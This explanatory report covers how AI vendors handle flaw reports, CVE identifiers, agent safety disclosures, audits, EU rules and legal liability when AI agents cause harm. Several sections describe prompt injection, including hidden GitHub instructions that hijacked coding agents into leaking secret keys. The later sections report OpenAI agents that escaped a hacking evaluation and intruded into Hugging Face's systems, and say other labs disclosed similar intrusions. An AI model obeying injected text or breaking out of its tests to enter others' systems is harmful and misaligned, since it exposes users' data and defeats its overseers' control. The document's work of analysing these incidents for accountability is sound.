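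Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors, including model developers, application developers and companies that sell tools for building AI. They took the vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the retailer would not be in the sample, though its software supplier might be.

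Piao and colleagues found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 vendors (36%), not even an e-mail address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy without rewards, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. The policies of 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks. Model developers did best, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among suppliers of data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues think many of these suppliers are young companies that put growth before security. They also think outsiders may find it harder to reach and attack a data-science platform than a public app.

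Policies that mention AI are also more likely to offer some kind of safe harbour (two-thirds do, compared with 18% of the rest) and to commit to a response time (65%, compared with 31%). Of the 33 bounty programmes that publish prices for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws, nine usually pay more and four pay less.

### Which flaws a company will consider

A policy usually lists the kinds of flaw that are in scope, meaning that the company will consider reports about them. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts for nine kinds. Each total is the number of mentions of that kind of flaw in the 48 policies that discuss AI.

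| Kind of flaw | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to someone else's data | 9 of 9 mentions | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
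| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The totals are small, and the 71% for prompt injection is easy to misread. At most ten of the 264 vendors (less than 4%) expressly invite reports of prompt injection, though others may accept them under general wording.

Companies almost always accept reports of flaws that they describe by result, such as access to someone else's data. They are less consistent about flaws described by the method of attack or by the model's output. The retailer's leak can be described by its method, a prompt injection, or by its result, a stranger's access to customer records. A researcher who found the weakness would probably do better to report it as a data leak.

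Companies that exclude a kind of flaw most often say that it has no demonstrable effect on security (eight vendors) or that the model is behaving as expected (seven). Others say that they cannot reproduce such problems reliably, that the risk is low or that they cannot patch a model. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the session of the person who carries them out, and the number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

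These are good reasons not to pay for each new jailbreak, but they don't apply to an attack in which one person's text exposes another person's data. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a broader distinction between security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against large-scale misuse. Google accepts reports of abuse risks through a separate programme. Prompt injection has features of both, because nobody can remove the weakness from the model but an application developer can often remove the route from a stranger's text to a powerful tool. Even where no fix exists, customers need to know about the risk so they can restrict the agent or stop using it.

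Some large companies have widened their rules since Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025. OpenAI had argued that problems with models suit bug bounties poorly because nobody can fix them directly, but its *Safety Bug Bounty* now accepts reports of serious risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as an attacker's text reliably hijacking somebody else's agent.

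### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight offer a separate way to report AI flaws, without rewards, as OpenAI did at the time.

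The 115 silent vendors have a policy or contact address that doesn't mention AI, but they don't necessarily refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor, a coding tool in this group, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform that hosts their policy has added AI categories to its reporting form, but researchers can't tell whether the vendor will accept a report in those categories.

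The third profile's name, "restrictive," is a little misleading. Only seven of its 103 members refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the companies without any reporting channel. Piao and colleagues may have missed a contact address for some of those 96, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss it too.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and 260 academic papers to see whether policies keep up with events. (The paper's methods section gives the number of papers as 359.) Vendors generally addressed AI flaws later than researchers did. For example, academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample clearly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection seems to have been shorter. Piao and colleagues date the first policy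 to mention it to 2020, which is surprisingly early, as the term became common only in 2022.

The incidents and the policies also cover different problems. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. The comparison is less informative about security because the database relies heavily on news reports, and a company that quietly fixes a data leak may never appear in it. A vendor may also have accepted AI reports for years before it changed its policy.

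Reports of security flaws can also fail to reach the right company. Someone who finds that the retailer's assistant obeys hidden instructions may not know which company built it or whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application developers either forward such reports to the model developer or name the models they use and link to the relevant policy.

### Why a known flaw may have no public identifier

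The CVE Program gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2004-2761, and a record of the products affected. Many companies use scanning tools that compare their installed software with these records. If a flaw has no record, the scanner does not report it, even if the developer has already fixed it in a later version.

The company that makes a product often decides whether a flaw in it gets an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first opportunity to assign one to the authorised organisation best placed to judge the product, which in many cases is the supplier. If the flaw is public and the supplier declines or fails to reply within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. The supplier has most influence while the flaw is secret, because if it denies that the flaw is a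 vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute.

Much in the rules supports giving AI flaws an identifier. They define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, which would cover the retailer's leak. An organisation may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and also in cases of real doubt.

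But the section on what counts as a vulnerability doesn't mention prompt injection, and a supplier that wants to call a flaw expected behaviour can find support elsewhere in the rules. They say that a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method is normally not a vulnerability. A filter that catches most injected instructions could fit that description, so a supplier might argue that text that gets past it needs no identifier. This argument is much weaker if the underlying fault is that the harness lets strangers' text trigger access to customer records.

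Another exception applies to insecure default settings. These should normally count as vulnerabilities, but the organisation may decide otherwise if a default is consistently well documented and widely known. ServiceNow left its risky feature on and updated the documentation. Doing this would help a supplier argue for the exception, but it wouldn't make customers who don't read the documentation any safer.

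When many products share a weakness, the number of vulnerability identifiers assigned depends on whether developers can use the shared component securely. If they can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If they can't, one identifier covers the component. Anthropic and OX Security disagreed about much the same question with MCP.

In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE identifiers. The working group that wrote it thought most problems arise in applications, not models. If so, application developers would have to do most of the reporting and publishing. But Piao and colleagues found that only 17% of vendors other than model developers had policies that covered AI.

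If a supplier has no authority to assign identifiers, researchers can turn to a fallback office. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs one that can also act after a valid dispute. But these offices are under strain. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum (2026) described growing queues and large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or wrong. The fallback offices often have incomplete information and depend on overloaded suppliers to confirm a flaw.

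Even a promptly issued identifier would do little to help the retailer directly. The retailer's assistant runs on the software supplier's computers, so the retailer has nothing installed for a scanner to examine. The supplier could use the identifier to find and replace a faulty component, but the retailer would learn of the flaw only if the supplier told it.

### Three bounties and no public warning

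A case that became public in 2026 shows how customers can miss a flaw that the vendor takes seriously. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan found that instructions in material on GitHub could hijack the three companies' coding agents when they read it, and the agents then gave away secret keys. Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the report a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

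Anthropic added a note on security to its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned an identifier, so a customer that kept using an older version would have received no alert from its scanner.

The companies' best defence is that suppliers usually announce a flaw together with the version that fixes it, whereas prompt injection has only partial remedies, so an announcement might suggest that the new version is safe. But the CVE rules don't require a fix, and they recommend publication when customers need to act or judge the risk for themselves. Related flaws also have identifiers, including three that The Next Web mentions for a tool that Anthropic itself published for MCP.

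A single case doesn't show how often this happens. Yet Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues rate as most supportive of reports about AI flaws. A good disclosure policy makes it easier for researchers to report a flaw to the company, but doesn't oblige the company to tell its customers.

### What developers publish about their agents

Before signing a contract, a buyer has to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of their 30 agents, including protections against attack, test results and known incidents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries as of 31 December 2025. Business agents, the type the retailer would buy, had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

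Claude Code was the only agent for which all eight kinds of information were available. Only four agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a safety report separate from the underlying model's. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the study's lead author criticises developers who "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

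General security standards are much more common. Staufer and colleagues found such a standard for 25 of the 30 agents. A buyer can therefore usually learn that a supplier has passed some kind of audit, but can rarely learn how the agent behaves under attack.

A bank that negotiates its own contract may see test results that a supplier keeps confidential, but smaller buyers are unlikely to get the same access. When Staufer and colleagues sent companies draft entries on their agents and gave them four weeks to respond, 23% replied, with substantive comments on only four agents.

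### Common benchmarks

Anthropic points out that nobody independently verifies companies' own prompt injection tests. It wants standards bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry groups to maintain shared benchmarks, so that buyers can compare how products perform on the same test. Gray Swan's public tracker now does some of this for models. The retailer would still need to know how its own assistant performs with its particular harness and tools.

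Ratings of whole products come closer to showing buyers how secure a system is. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents on how easily an attacker can compromise them, how much damage could follow and how well their defences work. A security vendor publishes the ratings and may gain customers if the results alarm buyers, so the ratings are more useful for choosing questions to ask a supplier than for reaching a final verdict.

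Good tests are expensive because successful attacks can be rare. To be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. If one round of testing costs $30,000 and each of an assistant's 1,000 customers pays for its own, they spend $30 million in total, while sharing one round would cost each customer $30.

However, no customer has much reason to pay for the shared test, because the others could read the results for free. Governments could pay, or charge developers a fee. If a testing company pays, it has to recover the money elsewhere, and its other customers may include the developers it ranks. The tester should disclose any such customers, though having them doesn't make the results wrong.

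Anyone can use a public benchmark to compare products, but buyers will find it harder to rely on one in a dispute, because they usually have no contract with the tester and cannot recover their losses if the score is misleading. Developers can also train their models on known attacks without making the models much safer against new ones. A benchmark therefore needs some secret attacks, and somebody has to pay to replace them regularly.

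### Audits and certificates

An audit can reveal more than a benchmark because the auditor can inspect private records and the product's actual settings. Many suppliers already offer a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The newer ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. These show that a supplier has orderly processes for tasks like removing former employees' access. The audits behind them do not normally test whether an assistant obeys an instruction in a returns form, so the retailer's supplier could have held all three when the leak happened.

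A useful certificate for an agent would have to list the model version, harness, tools and permissions the auditor tested, which attacks the auditor tried, and how many succeeded. If the supplier later connected the agent to e-mail, the certificate should lapse until someone tested the new combination. Such a certificate would cost more and be harder to sell than a badge that lasts a year. Some voluntary frameworks already call for this kind of evidence from suppliers.

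The supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor, and passes the cost on in its prices. The supplier may then look for a lenient auditor, as Anderson's experience with product evaluations suggests. A group of buyers or a regulator could choose the auditor instead, with the supplier still paying the fee. An insurer that covers the losses would also have reason to want a strict audit.

Buyers can rely on audits only to a limited extent. A SOC 2 report is meant for existing and prospective customers who know enough to interpret it, and suppliers usually share it in confidence. The auditor owes its main duties to the company that hired it, and British and American courts are generally reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors for careless work. A buyer is better protected if the supplier promises in the contract that the report is accurate and that it will disclose later changes. Shoppers whose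 records leak have no such promise and will probably never see the report.

### What European law requires suppliers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of documentation, and its Cyber Resilience Act requires some disclosure of vulnerabilities in software and connected devices. Some of these requirements had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | Who pays | Who may use the information |
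|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: document general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then | Model developer | Companies that build the model into their systems; regulators on request |
| AI Act, Article 25: agree in writing what suppliers to high-risk systems must provide | 2 December 2027 for most; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Supplier, unless the contract shares the cost | The provider of the high-risk system |
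| Cyber Resilience Act: report attacks and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Manufacturer | Authorities and affected users |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design, updates and disclosure policies | 11 December 2027 | Manufacturer | Customers and regulators |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that plan to build on it. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The duty would help the retailer's software supplier, but the supplier does not have to pass the documents on to the retailer. The required contents include the model's intended tasks, its design and the kinds of data used to train it, but not how often prompt injection succeeds. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model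 is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act would give application developers more detail by requiring a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that a supplier must provide. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so an assistant that handles returns would not normally qualify. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except for developers of general-purpose models. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules.

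The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with quiet fixes. Since September, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. It must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. These duties also apply to products that were on sale before the rules began. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a manufacturer can't escape the duties by calling the weakness expected behaviour.

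The reporting duty would probably not have applied to Guan's findings, though, because a researcher's demonstration is not an attack by a criminal. The wider duties that begin in December 2027 come closer to covering them. Manufacturers will need a disclosure policy and a contact address, which many of the 96 vendors without a channel lack. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they issue a security update. What they must publish is less clear if their only response to a prompt injection flaw is a new paragraph in the documentation.

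Even then, the retailer may gain little, because the Act covers products such as software that a customer installs, and the online services those products need to work. The Act would normally cover a coding agent on a programmer's laptop if a company sells it in Europe. It probably would not cover an assistant that the retailer's staff use entirely through a web browser, so the retailer would have to ask the software supplier for a contract term requiring prompt notice of flaws in the software.

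## Who pays after a failure

A retailer can choose its AI assistant carefully and still have its customers' records stolen in an attack. Each party then bears its own losses unless a contract, the law or an insurance policy requires someone else to pay. Who pays matters to others besides the victims, because a company that expects to pay for the next leak has a reason to prevent it.

### Four routes to compensation

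Someone who sues for compensation, known as the claimant, has four main routes, and each requires different proof.

| Route | Who can use it | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle after an AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who has a contract with the defendant | The defendant broke a promise, which caused the loss | Caps and exclusions |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | The defendant took less than reasonable care, which caused a kind of harm the law compensates | Purely financial losses often don't count |
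| Product liability | Mostly people with injuries or damaged property | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The software may not count as a product, or the loss may not count |
| Computer misuse law | The owner of the computer or data | The defendant gained access without permission, usually on purpose | The company may not have known what its agent was doing |

The retailer's best claim against its software supplier is for breach of contract. If the supplier promised that the assistant would not send customer data outside the company without approval, and it did, the retailer has to prove only the broken promise and the resulting loss. If the supplier promised only reasonable care, the retailer must also show that a careful supplier would have done better. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) warns suppliers against promising that an AI system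 will be "error-free" and suggests they promise things they can control, such as completing agreed tests or installing agreed security measures. These narrower promises can suit buyers too, because buyers can fairly easily establish whether the supplier kept them.

The recipient of the birthday present has no contract with anyone involved, so a negligence claim is a more natural route. Such a claim is difficult partly because nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care for an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cautions that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer. The type of loss can be a bigger obstacle, because British and American courts generally don't award compensation in negligence for purely financial losses between strangers, though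 there are exceptions.

Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on how carefully its maker behaved. American claimants who challenge a product's design often have to show that a safer design was feasible. For the retailer's assistant, an obvious candidate would be an approval step before each outgoing e-mail. It is less settled whether software is a product. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 decision in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. The court decided only that the case could continue, and the claims concerned harm to a user, not an attack.

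Computer misuse laws were written with human intruders in mind. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue anyone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Intent is easy to prove when a company builds an agent to enter a particular system. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts, which the account holders had asked it to do but Amazon had not agreed to. The dispute then went to an appeals court. Proving intent is much harder when a company's agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to.

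### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It wrongly answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets on that basis, and Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow late applications.

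Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site. The customer, Moffatt, won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

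The ruling is well known but has limited authority, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also concerned wrong information, not an attack. Nobody relied on anything the retailer's assistant said, so a shopper would have to prove that the retailer should have protected the records better. That is harder to establish than whether a statement about fares was true.

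Still, other authorities support the tribunal's main point, that a deployer cannot treat its own software as a separate party. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. Schneier (2026) says in *AI and Liability* that the law should hold companies responsible for what their AI agents do, as it does for their staff. Otherwise, he argues, businesses would have a reason to replace people with software that is cheaper and also relieves them of liability.

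Schneier also describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries. Google had both built and deployed the system, so the ruling gives no guidance on how to divide liability between two companies. But it suggests that a general warning to check the AI's output may not protect a company from liability to people its AI harms.

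### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has ruled out the kind of argument Air Canada made. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers the whole chain, from the model developer to the retailer.

AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself, but it does not create strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence or another legal claim. The defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others share the blame. In the retailer's leak, the software supplier could not argue that the assistant chose by itself to send the records, but it could argue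 that the retailer gave the assistant too much access. The model developer could argue that the supplier should have added an approval step. AB 316 does not help a court divide the loss among these companies.

### Europe's revised product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for some kinds of harm caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

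The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. In that respect, it is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and an attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The maker of a defective component, such as a model inside an assistant, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the damage, which the defendant must then disprove.

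These rules are strong, but they cover few of the losses that attacks on business software usually cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a machine that an attacker has hijacked | Yes | Negligence |
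| A consumer's family photographs, deleted by an agent | Yes | Contract, up to any cap |
| A shopper's leaked address and order history | No | Data protection law |
| The retailer's investigation costs and lost trade | No | Contract with its supplier |
| A company's live database, deleted by a coding agent | No | Contract with its supplier |

Shoppers in Europe can also claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that fear of misuse after a leak can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the relevant information, much as the American rule on cash machines did. Shoppers would normally claim first against the retailer, which decided how to use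 the data, and the retailer could then seek a contribution from its supplier.

California's privacy law is less helpful here. It gives consumers a fixed sum when careless security leads to the theft of certain data, such as a name together with a social security number. The theft of names, addresses and order histories would not qualify.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants recover other losses through fault-based claims under national law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Both businesses and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business without a useful contract therefore still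 depends on ordinary national law.

### How far a contract can exclude liability

Providers' standard terms cap what they pay. Under one such cap, the software supplier could recover at most $60,000 of a $250,000 loss from its model developer. Whether such a cap holds depends on who is claiming and for what. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Many other exclusions in its standard terms with business customers are valid only if they are reasonable. American courts mostly enforce caps between businesses, with exceptions, such as fraud, that vary by state.

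Frankfurt Kurnit also points out, in PYMNTS's account, that contracts between vendors and the businesses that use their products "do not bind consumers or regulators". A term that makes the business customer solely responsible for an agent would not stop a shopper from suing the model developer. If the developer lost, it could then use the term to seek reimbursement from the customer. The shopper might be paid in full while the loss still falls on a company that could not have prevented the attack.

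### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest real case of harm to a third party began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the break-in arose in an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents left the test and spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was not a customer in that test and had no contract that covered it, so it could not have refused the risk or charged for it.

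The damage seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models or data. Hugging Face still had to investigate, and its staff pieced together about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI paid for its own review, outside advisers and new safeguards. Press accounts give no total cost for either company and mention no payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face.

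Hugging Face would find it difficult to recover its costs by any legal route. It has no relevant contract. Its loss is mainly staff time and other expenses, which negligence law often does not compensate. OpenAI could also point out that Hugging Face's own investigation found two flaws in its systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the loss best because it counts the cost of responding to an intrusion, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI, and not just its software, intended the access.

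Others have sued instead. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a case against two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a contract between California and OpenAI.

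Much of the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In its complaint, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. California also alleges that an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If the court accepts that account, OpenAI will find it hard to present the later escape as a surprise.

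OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out his company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His point has some force because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own systems, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But it is a limited defence to negligence, because a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

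The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, the return of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The penalties would go to public funds, and the suit probably would not recover Hugging Face's investigation costs, because OpenAI did not gain that money. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the penalties.

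A non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued OpenAI, under California's computer misuse law and the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI is contesting the case and, according to Dickinson Wright, points to the report it published, its slower development and a model it held back on safety grounds. Florida's Attorney General also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first accusing them of concealing ChatGPT's dangers to users, including children. The state has since asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and its filings now mention agents escaping their tests. Fifteen states have demanded information from OpenAI without suing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

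A third party harmed by an AI agent can't sue anyone until it knows whose agent it was. Hugging Face was better placed than most victims because it had the skill to work out what had happened. RubyGems, a registry of free software, had to suspend new sign-ups in May 2026 during an attack that independent researchers later linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

### What Congress might change

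Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. None has become law, and any that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Deployers and developers | Hacking by agents |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Developers | Their models' unintended actions against third parties |
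| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Defective design, missing warnings, broken guarantees, unreasonably dangerous products |
| Trump America AI Act draft (March 2026) | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Similar claims, expressly including financial harm |
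| RISE Act (June 2025) | Professionals who use AI | Errors in their work, with developers protected if they disclose how their systems work |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a deployer liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Both could face civil and criminal liability. The bill would therefore give each party a duty that roughly matches its control.

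In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because the test was designed to measure that, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would probably not help the retailer's shoppers, because their records leaked through an assistant that had permission to read them and did not hack anybody.

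The SAFE AI Act draft may reach further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its liability rules as ambitious because they would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Sending shoppers' addresses to an attacker could well count as such an action. On that reading, the model developer would pay for the leak even though the software supplier wrote the harness and the retailer set the permissions. That would compensate the shoppers, but unless the developer could recover part of the money from the supplier and the retailer, those two would have less reason to take precautions.

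Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The AI LEAD Act defines "developer" to include anyone who designs or codes a covered AI product, so the retailer's software supplier would be a developer too. According to the summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, if the developer is in court and solvent, the court must dismiss the deployer unless the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If nobody can make the developer pay, the deployer is liable instead and can try to recover the money later.

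The rule protects small deployers from paying for a design they could not change, and it gives victims somebody to sue if they cannot reach a foreign developer. Its weakness is that granting careless permissions counts as neither modification nor deliberate misuse. A retailer that needlessly gave its assistant access to every record could therefore be dismissed from the case under the bill, though it might still be liable under existing state law.

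The AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, even if they had exercised "all possible care" (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Claims about defective design would be harder to prove, because claimants would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act draft would drop that requirement where a design is "manifestly unreasonable". The draft also counts financial harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026), which matters for security because many losses are purely financial. Both proposals would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

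Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes the opposite approach. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, it would protect developers that publish how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for their own errors. Disclosure would help professionals judge a tool, but the bill relies on them being able to catch the tool's mistakes. That is more realistic when the AI drafts a contract than when it reads a document with an attack hidden in it.

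Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also thought existing tort law was flexible enough to cover many new cases. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, has written model bills for states that want to act first. One would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models and cancel any contract that forces others to indemnify them, so a developer could not pass a third party's claim to its customer. The second, its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would allow joint and several liability along the chain, so a claimant could collect the whole loss from any liable company. This would help a victim who cannot tell which layer failed,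 but the richest company could end up paying for the others' mistakes.

### How insurance could price security

Insurance can replace an uncertain liability with a yearly premium. If the premium depends on how secure a company is, the company saves money by taking precautions even in years without an attack. An insurer can also afford expertise that its customers lack. A shop with six staff cannot test an AI assistant, but an insurer with 1,000 such customers can test it once and refuse to cover its use until the supplier fixes any flaws.

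Suppose two retailers each hold 50,000 records. The first lets its assistant reach all of them and has an expected loss of $5,000 a year. The second limits its assistant to one order at a time, which reduces its expected loss to almost nothing. An insurer that can tell them apart would charge the first about $5,000 plus its own costs and the second very little, so the first could save nearly $5,000 a year by copying the second. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge both about $2,500, so neither saves anything by being careful, and the careful retailer has a reason to cancel its policy.

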